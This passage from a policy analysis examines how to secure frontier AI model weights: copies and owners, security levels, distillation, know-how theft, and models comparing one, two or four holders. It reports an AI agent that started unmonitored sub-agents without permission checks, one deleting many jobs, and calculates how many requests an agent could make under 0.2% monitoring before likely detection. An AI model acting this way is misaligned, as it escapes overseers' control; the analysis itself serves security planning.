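To apply these allocation models to weights, a defender needs to know how many copies exist, how well their holders guard them and what a thief would gain. Developers publish few of these facts. Much of the evidence comes from journalists, outside experts and short passages in developers' documents.

### Owners, copies and people with access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete at the frontier, and Chinese developers are some months behind. A thief who wants one of the best models therefore has about three owners to choose from. A thief who would accept a model up to a year behind has more options, but anyone can download the weights of some of those models.

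Copies of frontier weights are harder to count than their owners. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on SL5, said weights are stored mostly in data centres but sometimes also on researchers' laptops. Thiergart expected developers to phase out the laptop copies, but while any remain, protecting those laptops matters as much as protecting the data centres.

The number of data centres is also growing. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives this as one reason weights will become harder to protect, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. New computing capacity comes from several providers, some with less mature security than others. In the basic model's terms, n is rising and the defence at the weakest site may be falling.

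Each provider also brings its own staff. A cloud company's administrators may control machines that process the weights without having permission to copy them. Many more people will therefore have the opportunity to copy the weights than have permission.

Partners do not always need the weights. In the star layout, outsiders send questions to a defended centre instead, and an incident at Anthropic supports this arrangement. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its data had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Anthropic could not have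 recalled the weights if the contractors had held copies.

Some defences also weaken when a developer adds sites. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, which slows the theft of a large file. If the weights fill one terabyte and a thief can send out one megabyte per second unnoticed, copying them takes about 12 days. A thief inside ten data centres, each with its own limit, could take a different tenth from each and finish in 28 hours. A single limit for all ten would prevent this, but the developer would have to coordinate it across providers.

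AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, now also have access to sensitive machines. In a case described on ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

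Anthropic's monitors check only 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models use tools. If they sample requests at random, an agent could make nearly 350 requests before the chance that any had been checked reached 50%. The earlier calculation in which a search team usually catches a slow thief assumed much better coverage. Moving weights to fewer sites would not improve coverage unless the developer also monitored more of the activity there.

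### How close the leading models are

The case for consolidating owners depends on whether their models are substitutes. The best evidence that they are substitutes involves the ability to carry out computer attacks. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to invited users because it has this ability. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical abilities of the same kind, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

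A second sign came in December. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports US officials' disclosure that both companies had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A thief looking for a tool to attack computers might have gained much the same from either company. The models may differ more for other uses.

Lists of public products are a poor guide to what a thief could take. ai.rud.is notes that Fable 5, which Anthropic offers to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is restricted. Fable 5 differs in running behind broader filters, which block dangerous requests. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have the restricted model without the filters.

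Developers also hold models they never release. Anthropic's August report describes a "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Axios reports that Anthropic used both models heavily for coding and other work but had no plans to release Model 2. The improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, but a thief inside the company could still have taken a model that no customer could buy.

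The gap between American and Chinese models determines how much a Chinese thief would gain. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality. Others replied that test scores do not show that China has solved its shortage of computing power and infrastructure. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought that Chinese developers might have very good unreleased models.

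The gap also varies by task. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could match the latest American models at finding security flaws but lagged at other tasks. The blogger at ai.rud.is considers GLM 5.3, a freely available model, as capable as Mythos 5, though this is an opinion and not a test result. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say that China's embrace of published weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

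A thief gains less from stealing a model when the developer's lead over rivals is shorter. In the earlier example of a model that loses its value over a year, one attempt at a random time had an expected loss of 0.5. If rivals catch up in six months, the expected loss falls to 0.25. But comparisons of public models can understate the lead. If a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a thief who copies it on the first day of internal use gains those three months as well.

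Close competition at the frontier therefore strengthens the case for fewer owners. Strong open-weight models reduce how much is worth spending on protection under any ownership arrangement.

### How strong the defences are

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

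Anthropic's objection is serious because an outsider cannot easily see how a company divides its network or who can approve a copy. An assessment made without that access could be too harsh, or it could miss weaknesses. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3.

Anthropic's own account is better evidence, because the company has little reason to understate its security. Its August report says that its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It calls sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new techniques "out of scope", and says no frontier developer can stop them yet. Anthropic has direct knowledge only of its own systems, so it is less certain that OpenAI can't stop them.

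In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If both estimates are right, the two companies have moved up at most about one level in eighteen months. The comparison is rough because one estimate is a personal impression and the other is an outside assessment.

For sites at SL3, consolidation would help most against ordinary state operations. Suppose that an SL3 site stops nine out of ten OC3 operations, that effort is proportional to RAND's budgets, and that the ratio form applies. If an OC3 operation has an effort of 1, the site has a defence of 9, an OC4 operation has an effort of 10 and an OC5 operation 1,000. The table compares four such sites, each holding a full copy or a close substitute, with a single site that has their combined defence budget.

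| Attack | Chance of theft, four sites | Chance of theft, merged site |
|---|---|---|
| One OC3 operation | 10% | 3% |
| One OC4 operation | 53% | 22% |
| Four OC4 operations, one per site or all at the merged site | 95% | 62% |
| One OC5 operation | 99% | 97% |

Merging more than halves the chance that a single OC4 operation succeeds, but barely changes the chance for a top-priority one. If money bought independent layers of protection instead, the merged site might do much better. Eight layers that each stop half of all attempts would together let through only 0.4%. Nobody knows whether four SL3 budgets could pay for eight layers that strong.

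Attackers can also see only part of these defences. Anthropic's report lists ten controls on its weights, including a requirement that two people approve any access, but the public version leaves out caveats on six of them. Attackers can therefore learn roughly how strong the defence is, and that it is not designed to stop states, without learning exactly where it is weak. This gives the defender some benefit from secrecy but little deterrence against states.

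### The intrusion into OpenAI

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI's systems with help from Anthropic's model Claude. They took over employees' accounts and submitted a harmless proposed change to the company's private code repository to prove they could reach it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). They stopped without examining the source code and reported the flaws, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

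The published accounts do not say that the researchers reached any weights. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which sources said the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The intrusion is therefore direct evidence of weak protection for know-how but only indirect evidence about weights, which may have additional protection.

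The operation was also small. According to Anadolu Agency, it began on July 23, and Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes the researchers dating the account takeovers to July 25. Three people working for a few days spent less time than the several weeks of work by one capable person that RAND allows for an OC2 operation. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presents the episode as a sign of how vulnerable frontier developers are. But the researchers were specialists, and one success does not show how many other attempts have failed.

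AI models appear to be lowering c, the attacker's cost per unit of effort. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's models from December 2025 to August 2026, finds that attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. In the effort model with a prize of 100 and a defence of 25, halving c from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of theft from 50% to 65%. The defender would have to double its defence to bring the chance back to 50%.

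The cost of deterrence rises in the same proportion. Deterring every attack would cost 200 instead of 100 with one site, and 800 instead of 400 with four full copies. Falling attack costs can therefore leave a defender able to afford deterrence at one site but not at many. If c keeps falling, the defender will eventually be unable to afford it even at one site. Defenders can use the same AI models to find and repair flaws, so it is unclear which side gains more. OpenAI released a repair within 14 hours of receiving the report.

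The case also suggests that attacks on different developers may not be independent. One of the flaws was in outside software, and Deutscher reports that Hacktron found the same series of flaws at Salesforce, a business software company. Rivals that buy the same products may therefore share a flaw, and having fewer owners would not remove it.

### Whether owners spend enough

In models with several owners, each owner tends to ignore losses that fall on others. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

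OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). Two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change its approach. The former employees' accounts may not be representative, because those who were unhappy about security may be more willing to talk to journalists than those who were satisfied.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the risks that developers describe and what they spend on security, and thinks the government should require them to do more. The two-owner examples lead to the same conclusion when outsiders bear most of the loss. Those examples leave out the pressure to keep up with rivals, which further discourages security because some measures slow research.

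In Mehta's account, Rosen names three such measures: cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access. A developer that adopts them while its rivals do not may lose its lead. The cost of a unit of defence therefore includes lost progress as well as money. Developers might agree to slow down together, or a regulator might impose the same standard on all of them, without merging anything.

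### The cost and timing of SL5

SL5 requires large investments at every site. A developer has to construct suitable buildings, buy special hardware and train staff to run them, and none of this can be done at short notice. Work on a draft SL5 standard therefore started with the requirements that need years of planning. To have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, developers would have to start now.

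These are fixed costs in the sense of the earlier models, and they favour having few sites. Thiergart argues that each added part of a system gives attackers another way in, so SL5 depends on making systems radically simpler. SL5 would also need help from the government, because companies lack its experts and its classified knowledge of the threats. If those experts are scarce, they can serve two sites more thoroughly than twenty.

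Government security methods do not transfer easily to AI companies. According to Thiergart, security clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would move to a remote site next to a data centre. Strictly separating information, as secret programmes usually do, would slow research too much. A central site would be secure, but it might fall behind if it drove away its best staff.

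Serving customers is a further difficulty. Thiergart lists whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5 as an open question. Suppose a model is stored at one SL5 site with a 1% chance of theft and at ten ordinary data centres with a 10% chance each. If the chances are independent, the chance that the weights are stolen from at least one site is 65.5%. Eliminating the risk at the SL5 site would lower this only to 65.1%, because a thief could still take the same weights from the data centres.

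A developer could reserve the SL5 site for unreleased models, such as Model 2, which only its own staff need, and copy them to ordinary data centres later. But staff would have to do much of their daily work through the protected site, and a delayed release would cost the developer revenue.

The lead time also limits what consolidation can do soon. A site that opens in 2029 can't protect the models of 2027, so the existing sites still need protection, just as Livermore needed its guards until the last material had left. During the move, both the old sites and the new one hold weights, so the number of targets rises before it falls. The spending also has a threshold, because a facility protects nothing until it is finished.

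### Distillation

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused China-based AI companies of doing this to American frontier models.

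The agencies' warning of September 2026 followed two years of similar reports. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. Google later reported similar attempts against its Gemini models, and disclosures in February 2026 described distillation on an industrial scale. Most of these reports come from the companies whose models the rivals copied, or from their government, and they do not establish how much of the Chinese developers' progress came from distillation.

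Consolidating the weights would not stop distillation, because the distiller uses the same service as any customer. Having fewer owners might help a little, because a distiller can divide its questions among three developers, each of which then sees only a third of the activity unless they share records. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves another model at high-risk tasks, so volume is one of the main signs to look for.

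Anthropic tries to make the transcripts less useful. Its service shows a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and another model rewrites some of the text produced between steps. Anthropic tested this by training models on the altered transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, the transcripts clearly helped less with coding and computer attacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

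Preventing distillation may make theft more likely. Anthropic warned in its August report that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close other ways to get a model's abilities. This is displacement between methods, like the hijackers who turned to kidnapping. The effort model can illustrate the size of the effect. With a prize of 100, a defence of 25 and a cost of 1, the chance of theft is 50% if the attacker can't use distillation. If distillation already gives the attacker 60% of the prize with little effort, theft adds only 40, so the attacker puts less effort into it and the chance of success falls to 21%.

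Closing the distillation route would then raise the chance of theft from 21% to 50%. The attacker's total expected gain would fall from 68 to 50, because it would lose the assured gain from distillation. The public might still be worse off if stolen weights were much more dangerous than a distilled model. A developer that blocks distillation should therefore protect its weights better at the same time.

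### Know-how

A thief can also take the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design knowledge that substantially improve AI systems. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much computing as one with the latest methods, a disadvantage that stealing those methods could remove.

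Methods are much harder to keep in one place than weights. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an important one may take only a few lines of code. A limit on how fast data can leave a building does not stop an employee from explaining a secret method in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to theft, and the experts they consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

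Two incidents fit this description. *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* (Paganini, 2024) reports that a hacker reached internal discussions among OpenAI's staff but not its source code. *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. Neither case required access to the machines that hold the weights.

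The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. If three developers merge, combine their best methods and share them with all their researchers, anyone who leaks can reveal the work of all three. Keeping the teams apart limits the damage but loses some of the progress the merger was meant to achieve.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for insights, to supplement those for weights. The two highest may require isolated and shielded workplaces, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The team expects these measures to conflict with productivity more than security for weights does, because they restrict daily work and not just a set of machines. A developer may therefore protect its weights strongly and its methods less strongly. In that case, a state with enough computing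 power could steal the methods and train a similar model itself. A criminal group without that much computing power would still need the weights, so consolidating weights is more useful against criminals than against rival states.

### Summary of the evidence

| Assumption | Evidence | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few owners hold the best models | Three leading American developers, with Chinese ones some months behind | A merger would remove only a few targets, but each of them matters | Medium |
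| Each owner has many full copies | Growing number of data centres and providers with uneven security | Fewer copies | High that fewer copies are safer, low on how many exist |
| Leading models are substitutes | OpenAI and Anthropic both have models with strong abilities in computer attacks | Fewer owners | Medium for computer attacks, low for other uses |
| A theft adds much to what the thief already has | American lead of perhaps six to nine months, but unreleased models may be further ahead | A shorter lead lowers the stakes for any number of sites | Medium |
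| Pooled budgets can stop the attacker | Current defences around SL3, with states out of scope | Fewer sites, mainly against ordinary state operations | Low |
| Attacks are becoming cheaper | Three researchers with an AI model reached OpenAI's code repository within days | Fewer sites, as long as one can still afford deterrence | Low |
| Sites fail independently | Different companies use the same flawed software | Weakens estimates for any number of sites | Medium |
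| Owners spend too little | Staff warnings, a former official's criticism and pressure from rivals | Common standards, with or without a merger | Medium |
| Each site has large fixed costs | SL5 needs special buildings, hardware and government help | Fewer sites, but not before about 2028 | High on the costs, medium on the date |
| Theft of weights is the main route | Distillation and leaked know-how need no access to weights | Reduces the benefit of fewer sites | High that these routes exist, low on their share of the harm |

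## One, two or four holders compared

If the leading American developers merged, or the government closed all but one of them, a thief would have one organisation to steal from instead of several. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined this change in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do nearly all the work people do. They call AGI development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the first stage of training a model.

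Theft is one of three issues they consider, along with races between developers and the concentration of power. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good because of the power it would hold. They reach no verdict on theft alone. They think a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that attackers would also want them more.

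### Fewer systems and more resources

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. In the forum discussion of the post, one commenter argued that several projects are only as secure as the least secure of them. Davidson and Hadshar replied that several projects don't need to match the security of a single one, as long as each is secure enough. That answer works if there is a level of security at which theft becomes almost impossible. But if each of four projects still has an independent 5% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 19%.

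Another commenter, Scher, noted that companies differ in how much they care about security, and a thief can choose the most careless. A government project only as careful as the average company would therefore be safer than the companies as a group. In Scher's example, a thief has a 50% chance of success against a single project. Against three independent projects with the same odds, the chance of stealing at least one model is 87.5%. Scher then lowered the chance to 33% for each project, since the thief would have to divide its resources and might be less interested, and the chance of losing at least one was still 70%. The three would be as safe as the single project if the thief's chance against each were 21%.

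Scher calls these numbers made up. They also depend on the three models being about equally capable, which Scher considers a bad assumption. But people who want several projects in order to balance power must make the same assumption, because a project that lags far behind cannot balance the leader.

A single project would probably have more money for security than any one of several projects, and its closer ties to the government would give it access to the best government expertise. Davidson and Hadshar answer that the government could instead provide strong security to several projects, or require it. Companies would have a strong financial incentive to comply if they could not operate otherwise, although compliance might be hard to audit. Research could also make strong security cheaper for everyone.

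In the discussion, one of the two expected that the US government could bring between two and five projects to SL4, and perhaps to SL5. By December 2026, the best-known developers had reached SL3 at most, one or two levels lower. The post itself says only that the two see no reason in principle why the government couldn't do this, and that they are not security experts.

### Stronger and earlier attacks

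Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to attract more serious attacks because it would have more resources and so might build a more capable model. They also think China would see the project's creation as a sign that the United States considered AGI decisive, which could persuade Chinese leaders to invest heavily in stealing the weights.

One commenter objected to the first reason, arguing that most of the danger depends on what a model can do, so a single project should be compared with several projects at the same level of capability. The weights would then be worth the same to a thief in both cases, and the single project would guard them better. If the single project also reached that level sooner, that would be a separate drawback. The reply, based on the second reason, was that China would try harder to steal even an equally capable model if the US government had pooled the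 country's resources to build it.

How much an American merger would spur China on depends on what China is already doing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses how a national project should work, describes the race as under way. It cites Chinese infrastructure investments of about $250 billion, adjusted for purchasing power, as a possible first step towards a national strategy. If that is right, a merger would add less to China's motivation. The commenter also noted that a government might centralise to make AI safe, which would send a different signal. Davidson and Hadshar thought this much less likely than a merger meant to beat China.

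Attacks might also come earlier, before the project had finished building its defences. Another commenter doubted this would matter much, because an early thief would get a weaker model that might not yet be dangerous. Davidson and Hadshar partly accepted the point, but were not confident that strong security would be ready before dangerous models were.

### A surface that grows with size

Merging developers removes duplicate security systems but not people or buildings. In Davidson and Hadshar's example, three developers have 100 employees each, and the government merges them and expands the staff to 1,000. At the earlier 0.1% chance of theft per employee, the chance that an insider steals the weights rises from 26% to 63%. It would stay at 26% if only 300 of the 1,000 could access the weights.

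A commenter thought the comparison should hold total resources fixed. A merged project of the same size would have fewer things to check, such as one set of software libraries instead of three. So the disagreement is mainly about whether a merger would bring a large expansion, which it probably would if the project were intended to beat China.

A large project can also depend on many organisations. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of an American fighter jet whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. Chinese attackers broke into some of the less secure companies working on it and used that access to reach others. They obtained many of the plans, although the government had strong reasons to protect them.

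The same difficulty arises in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which argues that a monopoly on AGI would make the weights easier to secure, but that involving more countries could make security harder. It proposes nine founding members, with data centres spread among them and half the computing power in the United States. Each member would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. The split is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. It would also hinder a thief who stole one member's part, but not one who reached a machine running the decrypted model.

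### Criminals and China

Davidson and Hadshar think a single project is more likely to keep weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China. If theft becomes harder, fewer groups can manage it. China is among the most capable attackers and has an additional reason to try because it is racing the United States.

A commenter replied that a harder theft is also more expensive for China, which should discourage it too. Davidson and Hadshar agreed, if nothing else changes. But the same increase in difficulty discourages a skilled attacker less, and a merger that reduced China's chance of winning the race without stolen weights would make stealing them more attractive. Whether the merger helps against China therefore depends on how much the added motivation offsets the added difficulty.

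### The comparison in numbers

These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the real risk. Suppose one, two or four holders share a security budget of 40. Each keeps a single full copy of its model at one site and must spend 4 on fixed costs before it can add any defence. The models are close substitutes, and each is worth V = 100 to the thief and costs the defender 100 if stolen. The thief sees the defences, makes one attack and pays c = 1 per unit of effort. Under the ratio form, it therefore succeeds with probability 1 − √(cd/V), where d is the defence at the site it attacks.

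| Holders | Budget of each | Defence of each | Thief's effort | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 24 | 40% |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 24 | 60% |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 18.5 | 75.5% |

Dividing the budget causes most of the difference. Without fixed costs, the chances would be 37%, 55% and 68%.

Late in the forum discussion, a commenter rated two projects as probably better than one overall, but also better than six. With six holders in this example, the chance of theft would be 84%. Going from six holders to two would lower that chance by slightly more than half as much as going from six to one. Someone who fears both theft and concentrated power could reasonably stop at two, though the example gives no way to weigh the two dangers.

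A single holder may also have overheads above 4, because it is larger. Its advantage over two holders would disappear if its overheads reached 24, and its advantage over four if they reached 34. The advantage depends too on where it keeps the weights. If it put full copies in four separately defended data centres, each with a fixed cost of 4, the chance of theft would return to 75.5%. With copies in nine countries, the chance would be 93%.

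### How much more valuable the prize can become

The comparison so far assumes the single holder's model has the same value as the others. Suppose now that merging makes the model more valuable to a thief, while the budget stays at 40.

| Value of the single holder's model to the thief | Chance of theft | Expected loss if the defender's loss stays at 100 | Expected loss if the defender's loss rises equally |
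|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 128 | 47% | 47 | 60 |
| 149 | 51% | 51 | 76 |
| 225 | 60% | 60 | 135 |
| 600 | 75.5% | 75.5 | 453 |

The expected loss is 60 with two holders and about 76 with four. If the defender's loss from a theft stays at 100, the single holder is safer than two until its model is worth 225 to the thief, and safer than four until it is worth 600. If the loss rises with the model's value to the thief, these thresholds fall to about 128 and 149.

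The first pair of thresholds is high because the chance of theft rises slowly as the prize grows. The single holder has 2.25 times the defence of each of two holders and six times the defence of each of four. The prize must grow by the same factors before the odds are equal.

When the defender's loss also rises, a merger makes theft both more likely and more harmful. At a prize of 128, the chance of theft is 17% higher than at 100 and each theft does 28% more harm, so the expected loss rises by half, from 40 to 60. The thresholds of 128 and 149 depend on the exact curve, unlike the first pair, because they depend on the chance of theft as well as the point at which the odds are equal.

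The relevant thresholds depend on why the thief values the weights more. If China tries harder because it sees the merger as a signal, the stolen model is no more dangerous than before, so the thresholds of 225 and 600 apply. If the merged project builds a more powerful model, a theft would also do more harm, so the lower thresholds apply. The commenter who wanted to compare equally capable models would leave the prize at 100, apart from any effect of the signal, and count the earlier arrival of dangerous models separately.

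Both effects could occur at once. Suppose the merged project's model would do 20% more harm if stolen and is worth 180 to the thief because of the rivalry. The chance of theft is then 55% and the expected loss is 66. The merger would be better than having four holders, but not better than having two.

A model's value could plausibly rise by 28% or 49%. Forethought's proposal for an international project includes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A model's value does not rise in proportion to the computing used to train it, but the larger runs are meant to put the project decisively ahead of competitors.

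A merger could also make theft less attractive. Under the same proposal, countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the equity and cheap, restricted access to the models. If these benefits reduced a country's potential gain from theft from 100 to 50, its chance of success against a single holder would fall from 40% to 15%. However, two or four holders could offer the same benefits, which would lower the chance to 43% with two holders and 65% with four.

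### If the merged holder gets a smaller budget

Davidson and Hadshar's definition of centralising includes shutting down every project except the leader. The closed companies would then have no reason to keep paying for security. If the remaining holder kept only its own budget of 10, it would have a defence of 6 and a 75.5% chance of losing its model, the same as with four holders, so centralising would give no advantage against a single attack.

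The surviving holder would need a budget of 20 to be as safe as two holders with 20 each, and the full 40 to reach the original 40% risk. The cuts at Y-12 suggest that the savings from a merger may not all go to the remaining site.

The government might add money instead. Doubling the total budget to 80 would cut a single holder's risk to 13%. Two holders sharing the same 80 would each have a defence of 36 and a risk of 40%, the same as a single holder with the original budget. The benefit of government resources is therefore separate from the benefit of having one holder, even if a merger makes the resources easier to obtain.

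### If every holder must meet the same standard

A rule could require every holder to have a defence of 36. Each would then spend 40, and the chance that a single attack succeeded would be 40% for any number of holders. The total cost would be 80 for two holders and 160 for four.

For two holders, the rule costs an extra 40 and lowers the chance of theft from 60% to 40%, which is worthwhile if a theft would cost society more than 200. For four holders, the extra cost is 120, and the loss would have to exceed about 340. These figures assume that the prize to the thief stays at 100. A single holder achieves the same odds for 40, so the extra spending is the cost of keeping several projects for other reasons.

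Shared research could lower that cost. Suppose half of the defence spending of 36 goes to designs and software that all holders can use once somebody has paid for them. Meeting the standard would then cost 62 for two holders instead of 80, and 106 for four instead of 160.

Enforcement matters as much as the cost. If three holders met the standard and the fourth had a defence of only 16, a thief who noticed would attack the fourth and succeed 60% of the time. Davidson and Hadshar's worry about auditing is serious because one bad audit can undo most of the benefit of the other holders' spending.

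### If the thief tries every holder, or there are several thieves

The rule produces equal odds only if there is one attack. The table also covers a thief who attacks every holder. It assumes that the thief chooses the best level of effort for each site and that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Arrangement | One holder | Two holders | Four holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget of 40, one attack | 40% | 60% | 75.5% |
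| Shared budget of 40, attack on every holder | 40% | 71% | 89% |
| Defence of 36 at every holder, one attack | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Defence of 36 at every holder, attack on every holder | 40% | 49% | 56% |

A single holder therefore still has some advantage even with perfect enforcement. The difference between one holder and two is nine percentage points, less than half the difference when the two share a budget and face a single attack. Flaws common to several holders would reduce it further.

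Several thieves may also act independently. Suppose three states each make one attack, and each values a copy at 100 even if another state already has one. With the shared budget, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 78% with one holder, 94% with two and 98.5% with four. Having fewer holders still helps, but the risk is high in every case.

If each additional thief adds to the harm, the expected number of successful thieves is a more useful measure. It is 1.2 with one holder, 1.8 with two and 2.3 with four, so using one holder instead of two cuts it by a third. A defender who cares only about preventing the first theft would benefit much less from using a single holder.

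### If thieves differ in ability

In this example too, a merger does more against proliferation than against China. Suppose a criminal group pays five times as much as a state for the same effort. Suppose also that, because of the race, the merger doubles the prize for the state but not for the criminals.

| Attacker | One holder | Two holders | Four holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| State (cost 1, prize 200 after the merger, 100 otherwise) | 58% | 60% | 75.5% |
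| Criminal group (cost 5, prize 100) | 0% | 11% | 45% |

Compared with two holders, merging into one removes the threat from the criminal group and barely changes the threat from the state. The state would be more likely to succeed after the merger if the prize rose above 225. Compared with four holders, merging into one reduces the threat from both attackers.

This supports Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion only for a defence that is strong enough to deter criminals but too weak to deter states. A single holder with a defence below 20 would still face criminal attacks, and one with a defence of 200 would deter the state as well.

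### If the attack comes early

Suppose a new single holder adds one unit of defence a month, reaching 36 after three years. An attack after 16 months would meet a defence of 16 and succeed 60% of the time, the same rate as an attack on one of two holders whose defences were already complete.

The commenter's point about weaker models still matters. If the model were worth only 50 to the thief after 16 months and would do harm worth 50, the chance of theft would be 43% and the expected loss 22, compared with 40 for an attack on the finished site with its more valuable model. So an early attack is worse than a late one only if the model becomes dangerous faster than the defences improve. A developer could avoid part of the problem by completing the new site before moving its best model there.

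### Inputs nobody has measured

No published study measures how much harder China or any other state would try to steal the weights if a single project held them. This is the most important gap for a choice between one holder and two, because a moderate increase in the prize can change which option is better. Intelligence agencies may know what rival states spend on attacks now, but that would not show how those states would respond to a merger.

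Davidson and Hadshar also leave open how large a merged project would be and how well the government could secure several separate projects. Forethought published their analysis as a rough research note, and it contains no estimates of the chance of theft. It is also unknown how much of each company's security budget would carry over to a merged project. That would depend on who paid for the new project and whether anyone required it to reinvest the savings.

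How the chance of theft changes with spending is also uncertain, especially when the attackers are states. It is unclear how many attackers would act independently, and how much developers' shared software would make attacks on several of them likely to succeed together. Nobody has measured how close rival models are in dangerous uses other than computer attacks.

The fixed cost of a highly secure site should be easier to establish. A developer planning one has to price the building, hardware and guards before construction starts, and could give those figures to a government considering a merger.
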